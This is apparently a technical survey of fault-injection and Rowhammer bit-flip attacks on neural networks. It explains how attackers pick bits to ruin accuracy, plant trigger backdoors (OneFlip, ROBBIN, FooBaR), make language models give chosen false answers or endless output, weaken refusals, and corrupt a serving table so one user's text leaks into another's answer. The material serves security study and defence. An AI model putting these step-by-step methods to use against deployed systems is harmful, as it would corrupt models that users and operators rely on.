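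In 2025, Ma, Pei and colleagues studied how such errors affect the training of language models. They ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for silent corruption. The errors in individual calculations were usually small, but training on the faulty machines could still end with different weights, and in some cases the loss rose suddenly. Because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, training may absorb a small error or carry it forward.

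Data from working fleets show that wrong values can pass through large, well-run systems without setting off an alarm, so a defender can't assume that an injected fault would be noticed. They also give a rate of accidental errors, and a sudden cluster of faults might look suspicious by comparison.

Records of accidental faults are of little use for estimating the damage an attacker could do. The sets of bit flips that would destroy a network are so rare that a fleet can survive thousands of accidental errors without encountering one. The records also can't show how often attacks happen, because an operator who finds a wrong value usually can't tell whether a worn-out transistor or a person caused it. Accident data measure the danger directly only when an accidental fault is already enough for an attacker, as with the faulty server signatures from which eavesdroppers could recover SSH keys.

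### Why safety targets assume random faults

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sets a target for a car's most critical functions of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. Manufacturers can estimate this rate because wear and radiation affect large numbers of identical chips in a fairly regular way.

The calculation multiplies the rate of faults by the share of faults that do harm:

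rate of harmful faults = rate of all faults × share that are harmful.

Suppose the memory that holds a car's floating-point network suffers one random bit flip a year, and 1.3% of flips are damaging, as estimated for VGG16. The car would then suffer a damaging flip about once in 77 years. Storing the parameters in 8 bits could make damaging flips far rarer. Random fault injection is the right way to estimate the share of flips that are damaging, and the calculation should account for graceful degradation.

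Both factors mean something different when someone causes the faults on purpose. An attacker who can aim well enough hits a harmful bit every time, whether such bits make up 1% of the memory or a millionth of it. The fault rate then depends on how many people want to attack the car and how easily they can, so it is no longer a property of the chip.

Safety engineers also rely on failures being independent. If two computers each fail once in 10,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. An attacker who has found a fault that works on one computer can use it on an identical one in the same minute, so multiplying the two probabilities no longer gives the chance that both fail.

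ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures and design errors. Carmakers handle deliberate attacks under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which requires them to rate an attack's feasibility, for example by how much time, expertise and equipment it takes. That standard sets no permitted number of attacks per hour.

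## Destroying a network's accuracy with a few bit flips

The bluntest attack on a network's integrity is to make the network useless. In an untargeted attack, the attacker changes a few stored parameters to reduce the network's accuracy to that of random guessing, and doesn't mind which wrong answers it gives. The attacker leaves the inputs alone, so the network fails on its users' ordinary images or questions until the operator reloads the parameters.

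A few random bit flips seldom destroy the accuracy of a network with 8-bit weights, so the attacker has to find the right bits. Trial and error is too slow. For the image classifier ResNet-18, it would take about 93 million trial runs, one for each bit, just to find the best first flip.

### Ranking bits by gradient

The Bit-Flip Attack, which Rakin and colleagues published in 2019, changes a network's weights to raise the loss L, which training lowers. The attacker calculates how L responds to each stored bit and flips the bits that raise it most.

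An 8-bit weight in two's complement has the value

w = s(−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + ... + 2b₁ + b₀),

where s is the scale factor and each b is 0 or 1. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is ∂L/∂w, the chain rule gives the gradient for each bit:

∂L/∂bᵢ = 2^i · s · ∂L/∂w for the lower seven bits, and ∂L/∂b₇ = −128 · s · ∂L/∂w for the sign bit.

A positive gradient means that changing the bit from 0 to 1 should raise the loss, and a negative gradient means that changing it from 1 to 0 should. If the bit already has the more harmful value, flipping it would lower the loss, so the attacker leaves it alone.

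The attacker works on a private copy of the network and searches one layer at a time. They rank the layer's bits by the size of their gradients, then flip each of the top-ranked bits in turn, measure the loss on a batch of sample inputs, and undo the flip. After searching every layer, they keep only the flip that raised the loss most. They recalculate all the gradients with that flip in place and repeat the search until accuracy falls to chance. If they test ten candidates in each of 20 layers, each round takes 200 trial runs instead of 93 million.

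This search found 13 flips that cut ResNet-18's accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%. The result was striking in 2019 because researchers had regarded 8-bit weights as much safer than floating-point ones. However, Rakin and colleagues only simulated the attack, and they assumed that the attacker knew every weight, had sample data and could flip any bit.

### One step on a toy neuron

The neuron from the background section has weights 0.5 and −0.25, bias 0.1, and inputs 1 and 2. With a scale factor of 0.01, the memory holds the weights as 50 and −25, or 00110010 and 11100111 in binary. The neuron's output is 0.1. Suppose the correct output is 0 and the loss is the squared error, so L = 0.1² = 0.01.

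The gradient of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Multiplying it by the inputs gives gradients of 0.2 for w₁ and 0.4 for w₂. The sign bit of w₂ therefore has a gradient of −128 × 0.01 × 0.4 = −0.512. The table covers the top two bits of each weight.

| Bit | Value now | Gradient | Predicted change in loss | Actual loss after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign bit of w₁ | 0 | −0.256 | −0.256 | 0 |
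| 64 bit of w₁ | 0 | 0.128 | +0.128 | 0.55 |
| Sign bit of w₂ | 1 | −0.512 | +0.512 | 7.08 |
| 64 bit of w₂ | 1 | 0.256 | −0.256 | 0 |

Two of these flips would correct the neuron's error, because they push its sum below zero and ReLU then gives 0, the right answer. The attacker instead flips the sign bit of w₂, which changes that weight from −0.25 to 1.03 and raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5 + 2.06 + 0.1 = 2.66.

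The gradient correctly predicted that the loss would rise but underestimated the increase by a factor of almost 14. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and flipping a sign bit is a large change, so the attacker measures the loss for the top-ranked candidates instead of trusting the ranking.

Recalculating the gradients after each flip also matters. The error is now 2.66, so the gradient with respect to the output is 5.32. The predicted rise from flipping the 64 bit of w₁ is now 5.32 × 0.64 = 3.4 instead of 0.128, so the attacker flips that bit next, which takes the output to 3.3.

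### Bits that real memory can flip

An attacker who uses Rowhammer can flip only bits stored in weak memory cells. The positions of these cells are fixed in the chip, and at any given time each cell flips in one direction only. The attacker may therefore be unable to flip the bit that would reduce the network's accuracy most.

Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, limited the search to bits that can be flipped on the target machine. Their attacker first records which of the machine's memory cells flip and in which direction. The attacker then builds a chain of harmful bits by ranking the network's bits by gradient, as before, and skipping any bit that has no matching weak cell.

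The restriction weakened the attack surprisingly little. On real computers, 2 to 24 Rowhammer flips reduced the accuracy of networks with 8-bit weights to the level of guessing. The tests covered 12 network structures and four datasets of images and spoken commands, and the attack took minutes. A network has many chains of flips that destroy its accuracy, so if one can't be produced in a given memory, another often can.

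Yao and colleagues found that flipping extra bits along with the chosen ones made the attack less effective. The search picks each bit assuming that only the previously chosen bits have been flipped, and an unplanned flip can partly undo the damage. Their attacker therefore needs to flip exactly the chosen bits, which is a much stricter fault model than one with random flips.

The attacker still needs to know the weights. Yao and colleagues argue that this is realistic because many services use publicly available networks that someone else trained, and because side channels can leak the weights of private ones. The first reason is stronger, since side-channel measurements have shown that reading every exact weight of a large trained network remains very hard.

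### Choosing bits without data

The gradient search needs sample inputs and many runs of the network. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither. The attacker reads the stored weights, picks a few large ones and flips their sign bits.

In 32-bit floating point, flipping a weight's sign bit turns w into −w, so the weight changes by 2|w| and the largest weights change most. But a weight's size alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network will lose. In the image classifier ShuffleNetV2, flipping the sign of the largest weight anywhere in the network removed only 0.13% of its accuracy. When the attacker chose only from the first ten layers, one flip removed 93.9%. Early layers detect basic features such as edges, and every later layer depends on their output.

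Attacks on convolutional networks need another rule, which is to flip the sign of only one weight in each kernel, the small grid of weights that slides across the image. Suppose a kernel detects edges by giving one pixel the weight 2 and its neighbour the weight −2. On a plain patch where both pixels have the value 5, it returns 10 − 10 = 0, meaning no edge. Flipping the first weight's sign makes it return −10 − 10 = −20, a false edge. Flipping both signs makes it return −10 + 10 = 0, the correct result for a plain patch. The second flip undoes most of the damage because the kernel can still detect edges, although its output has the opposite sign.

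With these rules, two flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, by 99.8%. Bits that do this much damage are extremely rare. In many of the 48 ImageNet networks that Galil and colleagues compared, even 100,000 random sign flips did no consistent harm. Hong and colleagues counted how many parameters were vulnerable, which gives little information about the few weights that an attacker would look for. This helps explain why they traced nearly all the damage to exponent bits.

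Galil and colleagues changed the weights in software and assumed that an attacker could write to them through Rowhammer or malicious software. Their attack needs no data, but the attacker must still have the weights to know which ones are large.

An attacker without the weights can sometimes use a substitute. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, considered a hospital that runs a private language model whose structure is public. The attacker downloads a public model with the same structure and looks for the layer that most changes the spread of the values passing through it. Within that layer, each weight gets the score

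|w| × (size of the input values that it multiplies),

and the attacker tries flipping the top bits of the highest-scoring weights. They then target the same positions in the private model.

This also saves memory. Almalky and colleagues estimate that calculating gradients for a language model with 8 billion parameters takes about 68 GB, whereas the parameters alone take 16 GB. The method uses the public copy to identify which bits to flip, and relies on known Rowhammer techniques to flip them in the victim's memory. It makes most sense when the private model is a fine-tuned copy of the public one, because large weights then tend to stay in the same places. I expect it to work less well against a model with the same structure that was trained from scratch.

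### Where quantization leaves a gap

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) goes furthest in reducing what the attacker must know. Its attack, CoarseHammer, requires knowing only the network's structure, including the number format of each tensor (a block of parameters that the software stores together, such as all the biases of one layer). The attacker doesn't need weights, gradients, data or a similar public model.

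CoarseHammer targets the few small tensors that developers keep at high precision when they quantize a network. Rounding these tensors would hurt accuracy and save hardly any memory. In convolutional networks they are the 32-bit biases, and in language models they are mainly the normalization weights, which rescale the values passing between layers.

A bias shows why this matters. It has to match the sum to which the network adds it, so its scale factor is the weights' scale factor times that of the inputs. If both are 0.01, the bias has a scale factor of 0.0001, and flipping bit k changes it by

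0.0001 × 2^k.

Flipping bit 30 of the bias changes it by about 107,000. One flip in an 8-bit weight with a scale factor of 0.01 changes the weight by at most 1.28, and 18 of the bias's 32 bits each produce a larger change than this when flipped. The network adds the bias at every position in the image, for every input, so a large error pushes that whole channel of the layer to the highest or lowest value its format allows, whatever the image contains.

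This is why a flip in a typical bias had 65 to 12,000 times the effect of one in a typical group of 8-bit weights. The researchers also found that flips did more damage in the high-precision tensors of four language models, but they gave no comparable factor.

So many bits in these tensors do harm when flipped that the attacker doesn't have to choose among them. The researchers first simulated this attack by flipping random bits in the high-precision tensors, assuming that every flip succeeds. They counted a run as a success if the network was then no more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

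| | Six convolutional networks | Four language models |
|---|---|---|
| Flips allowed | 32 | 64 |
| Runs that reached chance accuracy | At least 89.8% for each network | At least 81.5% for each model |
| Median flips in successful runs | 14 or fewer | 24 or fewer |

By comparison, 64 flips spread over all the parameters brought the language models to chance in at most 12.5% of runs.

Accepting any harmful bit also makes the attack possible on memory that rarely flips. Suppose the attacker has tested 1 GB of memory, which is m = 262,144 pages of 4 KB, and that each cell is weak with probability p. The chance of finding a page with a weak cell under one exact bit is about mp. If p is one in 100 million, this is 0.26%. If any of L bits in a page will do, the chance becomes

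1 − (1 − p)^(mL).

With L = 1,130, or about 35 biases, the probability is 95%. For a chain of 28 exact bits on 28 different pages, the probability is about 2 × 10^−113. The researchers simulated this kind of memory, which is more resistant than any of the 40 modules measured in an earlier study. CoarseHammer reduced networks to chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs, while the Bit-Flip Attack and DeepHammer never did. The margin depends partly on using chance accuracy as the standard for success. When the researchers instead counted a 10% relative loss of accuracy as success, DeepHammer did better than CoarseHammer in four of 24 combinations of network and memory.

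They also carried out the attack on nine of the ten networks using real Rowhammer flips on a desktop computer. In the median run, all four language models fell to 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and four of the five convolutional networks fell to about chance. The fifth, a version of ResNet-50 that sorts images into ten classes, fell from 96.1% to 21.6%. The attacker's program had to run on the same machine as the network but could not read the model file.

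Quantization limits the damage from a flip in a quantized weight, and since those weights make up most of the memory, it protects against random faults. It protects much less against an attacker who targets the values left unquantized. Reducing the weights' precision further doesn't help against such an attacker, because those values stay unquantized. In simulation, CoarseHammer succeeded in 96% of runs on a version of Llama 3.2 with roughly 4-bit weights, and in at least 94.6% on image classifiers with 4-bit and 6-bit weights. Storing each weight in a single bit raised the average number of flips that the Bit-Flip Attack needed on one small classifier from 28 to 541, but it also leaves the biases exposed.

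Further training also gives little protection. The researchers trained the six convolutional networks for another 50 passes through the data and flipped up to four bits before each pass. On four of the networks, accuracy fell to chance in every run. On the other two, training repaired some of the damage between flips, but average accuracy still fell from about 95% to between 16% and 25%.

### Collapse in language models

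A few bit flips can also disable a large language model, even though it has thousands of times as many parameters as a typical image classifier. Galil and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Flipping one sign bit in each of two experts reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 0%. These flips were again made in software. A damaged expert directly affects only the tokens sent through it, but the model then continues from its own faulty text, which may be why the damage spreads so far.

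Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report that a single flip reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. They searched files of Qwen and DeepSeek models for sensitive bits and found the most sensitive in the parameters of the attention and output layers. Smaller models were more fragile than larger ones. One bit can plausibly have a large effect wherever a file contains 16-bit floating-point numbers. In the common half-precision format, flipping the top exponent bit of a small number multiplies it by 65,536, which turns 0.02 into about 1,311.

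Yan and colleagues' claim that certain flips turned models malicious calls for caution. The models in that group answered only 5.2% of test questions correctly, so most of the damage was a general collapse in performance. The control group, with randomly chosen flips, scored 57.3%, which seems low if each model had just one flip. The description of the experiment also mentions "500-bit flip units", which is hard to reconcile with single flips.

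They say they also flipped such a bit physically, in as little as 31.7 seconds and with 100% success. They call the attack remote, but the attacker must first gain access to the victim's computer and run a program there.

### Answers that never end

A few bit flips can also make a language model more expensive to run while it still answers correctly. A model writes one token at a time and stops when it produces a special end token. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that in mixture-of-experts models, a small group of experts is largely responsible for producing that token. If the router stops choosing those experts, the model keeps generating tokens after its answer is complete.

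To find these experts, the attacker measures how often the router picks each one when the model ends a text and subtracts how often it picks that expert elsewhere. For an expert picked at 90% of endings and 10% of other positions, the difference is 0.8. The attacker then flips bits in the router, which scores every expert for each token and picks those with the highest scores. If an ending expert scores 2.1 and the highest-scoring unpicked expert scores 1.9, a flip that lowers the first score by 0.3 makes the router pick the other expert instead.

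The search takes little compute because the attacker runs the whole model once, saves the values that reach the router, and then recalculates only the scores for each bit. Lin and colleagues flipped three bits for each expert they wanted to exclude.

Lin and colleagues targeted 37 experts in Mistral's Mixtral model with 111 bit flips. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, the model's answers became 2,510% longer on average, while its accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 80.0%. The attack was much more obvious on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where targeting 40 experts cut accuracy on the same task from 81% to 16% and turned the text on other tasks into gibberish.

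"Endless" here means the model reached a limit of 1,024 tokens. The percentages are large partly because the normal answer to a sorting task is very short. The average increase of 5,912% in the paper's abstract comes from switching experts off by hand, not from flipping bits. Lin and colleagues changed the bits in software rather than by attacking hardware, but other researchers have flipped bits in GPU memory with an attack called GPUHammer.

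Such an attack harms whoever pays for the tokens. Under the usual classification, it harms availability more than integrity, and a test that measures only accuracy could miss it.

### Ruined ciphers and ruined networks

Decrypting a document with a faulty cipher usually produces random-looking bytes that software can't open. A faulty signature fails a check that anyone can run. The wrong output does little direct harm beyond the interruption, but it is useful to an attacker because of what it reveals about the key.

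An attacker who ruins a network wants the wrong answers themselves, and they look like normal output. A ruined ResNet-18 still takes a photograph and returns one of its 1,000 class names with a score, as quickly as before. There is no equation for checking whether the label is correct. A program that uses the label, for instance to open a door or reject a part on a production line, will act on the wrong one.

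An operator who checks for collapse can detect it easily by showing the network five photographs whose contents are known. A healthy network with 70% accuracy gets all five wrong with a probability of 0.3^5, or 0.24%, while one with 0.1% accuracy does so 99.5% of the time. The test needs more questions when random guesses are more likely to be right. Llama 3.2 scored 62% on the multiple-choice questions before CoarseHammer and 25% after it, so the damaged model would still get at least one of five questions right about three times in four. With 50 questions, a healthy copy would average about 31 correct answers and a damaged one 12 or 13, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

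## Causing chosen errors while accuracy stays normal

A ruined network is easy to detect, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed changes only some of the answers. For example, they might make a car's network mistake one particular stop sign for a speed limit sign but still read every other sign correctly. This is harder than ruining the network because it uses the same parameters for every input, so a bit flip that changes one answer can change others.

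### The goal as an optimization

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, wrote the attacker's goal as a formula. If θ stands for the network's parameters and δ for the changes to them, the attacker looks for the δ that minimizes

D(δ) + G(θ + δ).

D measures the size of the change, for example as the number of parameters changed. An attacker who flips bits can let it count flips. G adds up a penalty for each input that doesn't give the answer the attacker wants. For an input that should end up in class t, the penalty is

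max(highest score of any other class − score of t, 0).

The earlier photograph scores 5.0 for "cat" and 3.2 for "dog", so an attacker who wants "dog" starts with a penalty of 1.8, which falls to 0 when the dog score matches the cat score. For inputs whose answers should stay the same, t is the correct class, so the penalty is 0 unless the change gives another class a higher score.

The attacker can use only a sample of the images whose answers should stay the same, so a change that preserves the answers for the whole sample may still alter the answers for other images.

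### One bias or a few weights

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) simulated two attacks that differ in how much they disturb other inputs. The simpler one, the single bias attack, can raise one bias in the last layer. Each class has its own neuron there, which adds its bias to the class's score whatever the image shows. The table gives invented scores for three images and the network's answers after the attacker raises the bias for "dog".

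| Image | Score of the correct class | Dog score | Answer with bias raised by 2 | Answer with bias raised by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5.0 | 3.2 | Dog (5.2) | Dog (13.2) |
| Bird | 4.1 | 3.6 | Dog (5.6) | Dog (13.6) |
| Truck | 9.0 | 1.0 | Truck (dog has 3.0) | Dog (11.0) |

Raising the bias by 2 makes the network classify the cat as a dog, but it also misclassifies the bird, whose dog score was only 0.5 behind. In general, raising the bias by r changes the answer to "dog" for every image whose dog score trails the top score by less than r. If r is large enough, the network classifies every image as "dog", and its accuracy on ten equally common classes drops to 10%.

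The attacker can also change a bias in an earlier layer. Dumont and colleagues note that this version works only in networks with ReLU and needs a severe change to the bias. ReLU passes on the huge value that results, whereas an activation function that levels off at 1 would cap it.

The gradient descent attack tries to change how the network classifies one input without affecting the others. According to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the attacker uses gradients to find parameter changes that would produce the wanted class, then makes only some of those changes.

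Suppose three neurons feed the dog score. They output 2, 0 and 1 for the cat image, and 0, 3 and 2 for the bird image. The gradient of the dog score with respect to each weight is the output of the neuron that the weight multiplies, so the attacker raises the three weights in the ratio 2:0:1, say by 1, 0 and 0.5. The cat image's dog score rises by 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 to 5.7, above its cat score of 5.0. The bird image's dog score also rises, by 2 × 0.5 = 1 to 4.6, above its bird score of 4.1, so the network now misclassifies the bird too.

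The attacker then undoes the smallest change and checks whether the attack still works. With only the first weight raised, the cat image's dog score is 5.2, which is still high enough, and the bird image's dog score returns to 3.6. This single change raises the cat image's score exactly as much as raising the bias by 2, but doesn't affect the bird image's score because the two images activate different neurons. Another cat image that strongly activates the first neuron might still be misclassified as a dog.

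### From single images to whole classes

Liu and colleagues' method handles one chosen image at a time. Zhao and colleagues extended it to several images, each with its own target class. Their method alternates between adjusting the parameters to lower the penalty G and setting to zero every change smaller than √(2/ρ), where ρ is a constant that the attacker picks. With ρ = 200, the threshold is 0.1, so a change of 0.3 is kept and one of 0.05 is set to zero.

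In a like-for-like comparison, the fault sneaking attack lowered accuracy by 0.8% on handwritten digits and 1.0% on small photographs, compared with 3.86% and 2.35% for the 2017 method. But it could cause only about ten chosen errors at once. Zhao and colleagues also assumed that the attacker can set any parameter to any value its number format allows, which gives the attacker more power than the bit-flip model does.

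Later attacks only flipped stored bits, which attackers chose with gradient searches like the one used to ruin a network's accuracy. In one case, flipping 27 of 88 million bits made ResNet-18 label every hen in the ImageNet test as a goose. Accuracy over all classes fell from about 70% to 59.35%. Hens are one of 1,000 classes, so mislabeling only hens would have lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. The other ten or so points were lost to errors on other classes.

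### Backdoors from bit flips

An attacker who targets particular images has to know in advance which images the network will receive, which is difficult because a camera rarely takes the same picture twice. A backdoor avoids this problem by using a trigger, such as a small coloured patch. The attacker changes the network so that it assigns any image with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class and classifies other images as usual. Researchers report the attack's success rate on images with the trigger and the network's accuracy on images without it.

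The Targeted Bit Trojan (2020) installs a backdoor in a trained network. The attacker uses gradients to find neurons that strongly influence the target class, designs a trigger that makes those neurons produce large outputs, and then searches for weight bits to flip so that the large outputs favour the target class.

Suppose such a neuron outputs 0.5 for an ordinary cat photograph and 10 when the photograph carries the trigger. Flipping the bit worth 64 in an 8-bit weight with a scale factor of 0.01 can raise the weight by 0.64. This adds 0.32 to the ordinary photograph's dog score, too little to close the gap of 1.8, but it adds 6.4 when the trigger is present, enough to change the classification from cat to dog.

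*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Targeted Bit Trojan needed 84 bit flips on a small image classifier and that a successor, ProFlip, needed 12. Neither method accounted for which bits can flip in real memory.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips to one with an attack called OneFlip, which targets 32-bit floating-point networks. Flipping the top exponent bit does too much damage and flipping a fraction bit has too little effect, so OneFlip looks for positive weights whose exponent has a 0 at the top and exactly one other 0, and flips that other 0. For example, the weight 0.07 is 1.12 × 2^−4, with the exponent stored as 01111011. The flip changes the stored exponent to 01111111, or 127, which makes the weight 1.12. Every weight that meets the condition ends up between 1 and 2, which is large for a trained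 weight but far below 10^38.

OneFlip first chooses which weight to change, then computes a barely visible trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding into that weight. Earlier methods chose the trigger first and then searched for bits to match it. On average across four image datasets, including traffic signs, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with the trigger and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.06%. The attacker needs the network's weights and a few sample images. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a similar attack on quantized networks.

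### Designing around the memory chip

Even an attack that needs one flip can fail on real memory, because hammering also flips weak cells that the attacker didn't choose. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) accounted for how sparse flips are and planned for at most one per memory page. Roy and colleagues found that unplanned flips still spoiled this attack's results and did more harm to OneFlip's.

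ROBBIN instead designs the attack around every flip that a page of memory yields. As in DeepHammer, the attacker first maps the weak cells. The attacker then scores each bit of the network by how much flipping it should help the backdoor. For every pairing of a piece of the network with a page of memory, the attacker adds up the scores of the bits that would flip. A page that would flip bits with scores of 4, 1 and 1, for a total of 6, ranks above a page that would flip a single bit with a score of 5.

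The sum doesn't include interactions between flips, so for each piece the attacker tests the 20 best pages on a private copy of the network, applying all of each page's flips. The attacker then keeps the page that raises the success rate most, as long as accuracy stays above a chosen minimum.

Roy and colleagues tested this on three memory modules from different manufacturers, with two image classifiers in both floating-point and 8-bit formats. ROBBIN reached a success rate close to 90% while keeping accuracy above 83%. On the same modules, with the floating-point version of VGG-16, OneFlip had a success rate between 70.1% and 85.6%, and accuracy fell from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%. Both attacks used a trigger of the same size in the same place. This may not suit OneFlip, which normally fits the trigger to the weight it changes, but the loss of accuracy on clean images does not depend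 on the trigger.

ROBBIN's result is less impressive than it sounds because its trigger alone often makes an intact network misclassify images. The trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels on images of 32 by 32, about a tenth of the picture. Without any flips, it already made the 8-bit version of ResNet-20 assign 62% of images to the target class, and the floating-point version 49%. On the module where Roy and colleagues compared these figures, the flips raised them to 95% and 90%, increases of 33 and 41 percentage points.

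The 8-bit ResNet-20's accuracy also fell, from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%. A test on 1,000 labelled images has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so it would probably reveal that loss but could not reveal OneFlip's reported loss of 0.06%.

### Faults during training

An attacker can also inject faults during training. *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who can see the training images but not change them. Whenever the network trains on an image of the target class, the attacker makes the processor skip an instruction so that certain ReLU neurons output 0. The network learns to associate outputs of 0 from these neurons with the target class.

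Afterwards, the attacker can silence the same neurons with a suitable input, without any more faults. The neuron from the background section, with the sum 0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ + 0.1, is active for the inputs 1 and 2. Raising the second input to 3 makes the sum −0.15, which silences the neuron. The attacker writes a condition for each attacked neuron that it must be silent, and uses a program to find an image that satisfies all the conditions. The program can start from any picture, such as an icon, and the result looks like that picture with noise added.

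On handwritten digits, the network assigned the attacker's chosen class to 60% to 100% of these images, with as few as 25 neurons attacked, and stayed accurate on ordinary digits. However, *DeepBaR* (2024) reports that solving for the input worked only in simple networks with faults in the early layers, and proposes a different technique for larger networks such as VGG-19. Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) studied using Rowhammer during training to inject faults into the values that pass between layers.

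Injecting faults during training is hard because training usually runs on servers that outsiders can't physically access, and the faults must coincide with images of one class. The advantage for the attacker is that the error becomes part of the finished parameters, so the operator has no clean copy to reload.

### Faults as the trigger

In OneFlip and ROBBIN, a fault installs the backdoor and a pattern in the input triggers it. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026), the attacker instead plants the backdoor, for example by tampering with a network before the manufacturer installs it, and later triggers it with a fault.

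Hommes and colleagues first measured how electromagnetic pulses affect particular instructions on a microcontroller, and found faults that changed data in the same way each time. They then trained a network to output the attacker's chosen class whenever that change appeared in a feature map, the grid of values that a convolutional layer passes on. The attack does not alter the camera image, so defences that look for suspicious patterns in the input cannot detect it. They showed the attack on classifiers of digits and small photographs, using voltage glitches as well as electromagnetic pulses.

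The attacker has to tamper with the network and later be near the device at the right moment. Someone who can tamper with the network could instead plant an ordinary backdoor, which doesn't require being near the device, so this attack is only worth the extra effort against a user who checks for ordinary backdoors.

### Chosen answers from language models

*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) uses bit flips to change a language model's answers to selected questions. In the paper's example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers other questions correctly.

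A language model doesn't pick from a fixed list of classes, so the attacker needs a different penalty. TFL uses only the words that matter, here the false name, and averages

−log(probability that the model gives the word)

over them. At a probability of 0.001, a word contributes 6.9, and at 0.5 it contributes 0.69. The rest of the sentence doesn't count, which leaves the model free to phrase the answer normally.

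In each round, the search shortlists 100 bits, ranks them by how much each flip lowers this penalty, with a deduction for any harm to unrelated test questions and texts, and keeps the best. Guo and colleagues report that the attack succeeds with fewer than 50 flips on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, and damages unrelated answers much less than earlier attacks did. The attacker needs the weights and must run a program on the same machine. Bit flips can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

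### Faults that leave the parameters alone

A network on a server depends on software as well as its parameters, and a fault in that software can also change the results. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) ruined a network's accuracy by flipping a bit in the running code of a mathematical library instead of in a weight.

*JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that one flipped bit can slow down a language model without changing its answers. This can happen on servers that compile the model into faster code while it runs. The main processor repeatedly decides which compiled version to use and sends the work to the GPU. Each decision is a branch in the code, which a flipped bit can reverse. Reversing some branches sends every request down a slow route, while reversing others makes the model produce gibberish.

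In tests with real Rowhammer flips on four models, the slow route took 97 to 125 times as long, so a two-second answer would take more than three minutes. An accuracy test would not detect the slowdown. The attacker needs to know the compiler, which is public, but nothing about the model. The attacker still has to search for the right branch. The researchers narrowed the code down to 36,861 branches and ranked them for each effect. Of the top 20 branches for each effect, 5 produced gibberish and 10 caused the slowdown.

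*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) attacks the table that a server uses to find a language model's stored results. While the model writes, the server keeps the model's intermediate results for the text so far in numbered blocks, and the table lists which blocks belong to each request. Suppose the results for a patient's question are in blocks 2 and 6. If a fault flips the lowest bit of the second entry, 6 becomes 7. If block 7 holds results from an attacker's request, the model answers the patient partly on the basis of the attacker's text. The parameters, the patient's question and the stored results are all unchanged. A flip in the attacker's own table entry can bring another user's information into the attacker's answer.

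The researchers tested the first version on 248 medical scenarios based on patients' messages. Depending on the model and the judge, 5.2% to 41.1% of the altered answers recommended less urgent care than the original answer and still seemed to fit the question. The judges were language models, which may explain part of the wide range. The researchers also produced both effects with Rowhammer on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. vLLM's developers confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026 and proposed a patch.

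### Compared with a skipped password or signature check

The closest case in cryptography is a fault that makes a device skip a check. A device that verifies a password or signature makes one final decision, to accept or reject it. If a glitch makes the processor skip the branch that rejects, the device accepts any password or signature. The reversed branch in JITterFlip is similar, since one bit determines which of two paths the program takes.

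A fault that disables a password check is hard to notice, even if the attacker does nothing to hide it. If the check stayed disabled permanently, everyone with the right password would still get in, and the error would appear only when someone entered a wrong one. Hiding a fault in a neural network takes more work, because the network uses the same weights to classify the chosen image and all the others. Attacks on networks therefore include a penalty for side effects, but they still cause some.

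A tester can expose a disabled signature check by submitting any invalid signature, because the device must reject all of them. There is no equivalent test for a backdoored classifier, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger could try a great many images and see only correct answers.

An attacker who injects a fault into a neural network can also choose how large an error to cause, whereas a signature check either rejects a forgery or accepts it. Suppose a door opens when a network scores a face's similarity to the owner's at 0.8 or higher, and the attacker's face scores 0.65. A fault that raises every score by 0.1 still leaves the attacker locked out. Raising them by 0.2 lets the attacker in, along with anyone who used to score between 0.6 and 0.8, and raising them by 0.8 lets everyone in. The smallest rise that works is the hardest to notice.

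## Recovering a network's parameters with faults

Faults can also help an attacker copy a network. The attacker may compare correct and faulty outputs, test stored bits one at a time, or break the isolation that keeps one program out of another's memory. Each approach has a counterpart in attacks on cryptographic keys, but a network contains far more data to recover than a key does.

### Flipping the sign of one product

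In *SNIFF*, short for "sign bit flip fault", Breier and colleagues flip the sign of one product inside a neuron. Suppose the neuron multiplies an input x by a secret weight w and adds r, the sum of all its other products and its bias. Its result y before the activation function, and the faulty result y′, are

y = wx + r and y′ = −wx + r.

Subtracting one from the other removes r and leaves 2wx, so

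w = (y − y′) / (2x).

If x is 2, y is 2.5 and y′ is −0.5, the weight is 3 / 4 = 0.75. The attacker doesn't need to know r, which is 1 in both runs. The same method recovers the bias. Since no input multiplies the bias, it is half the difference between the two results.

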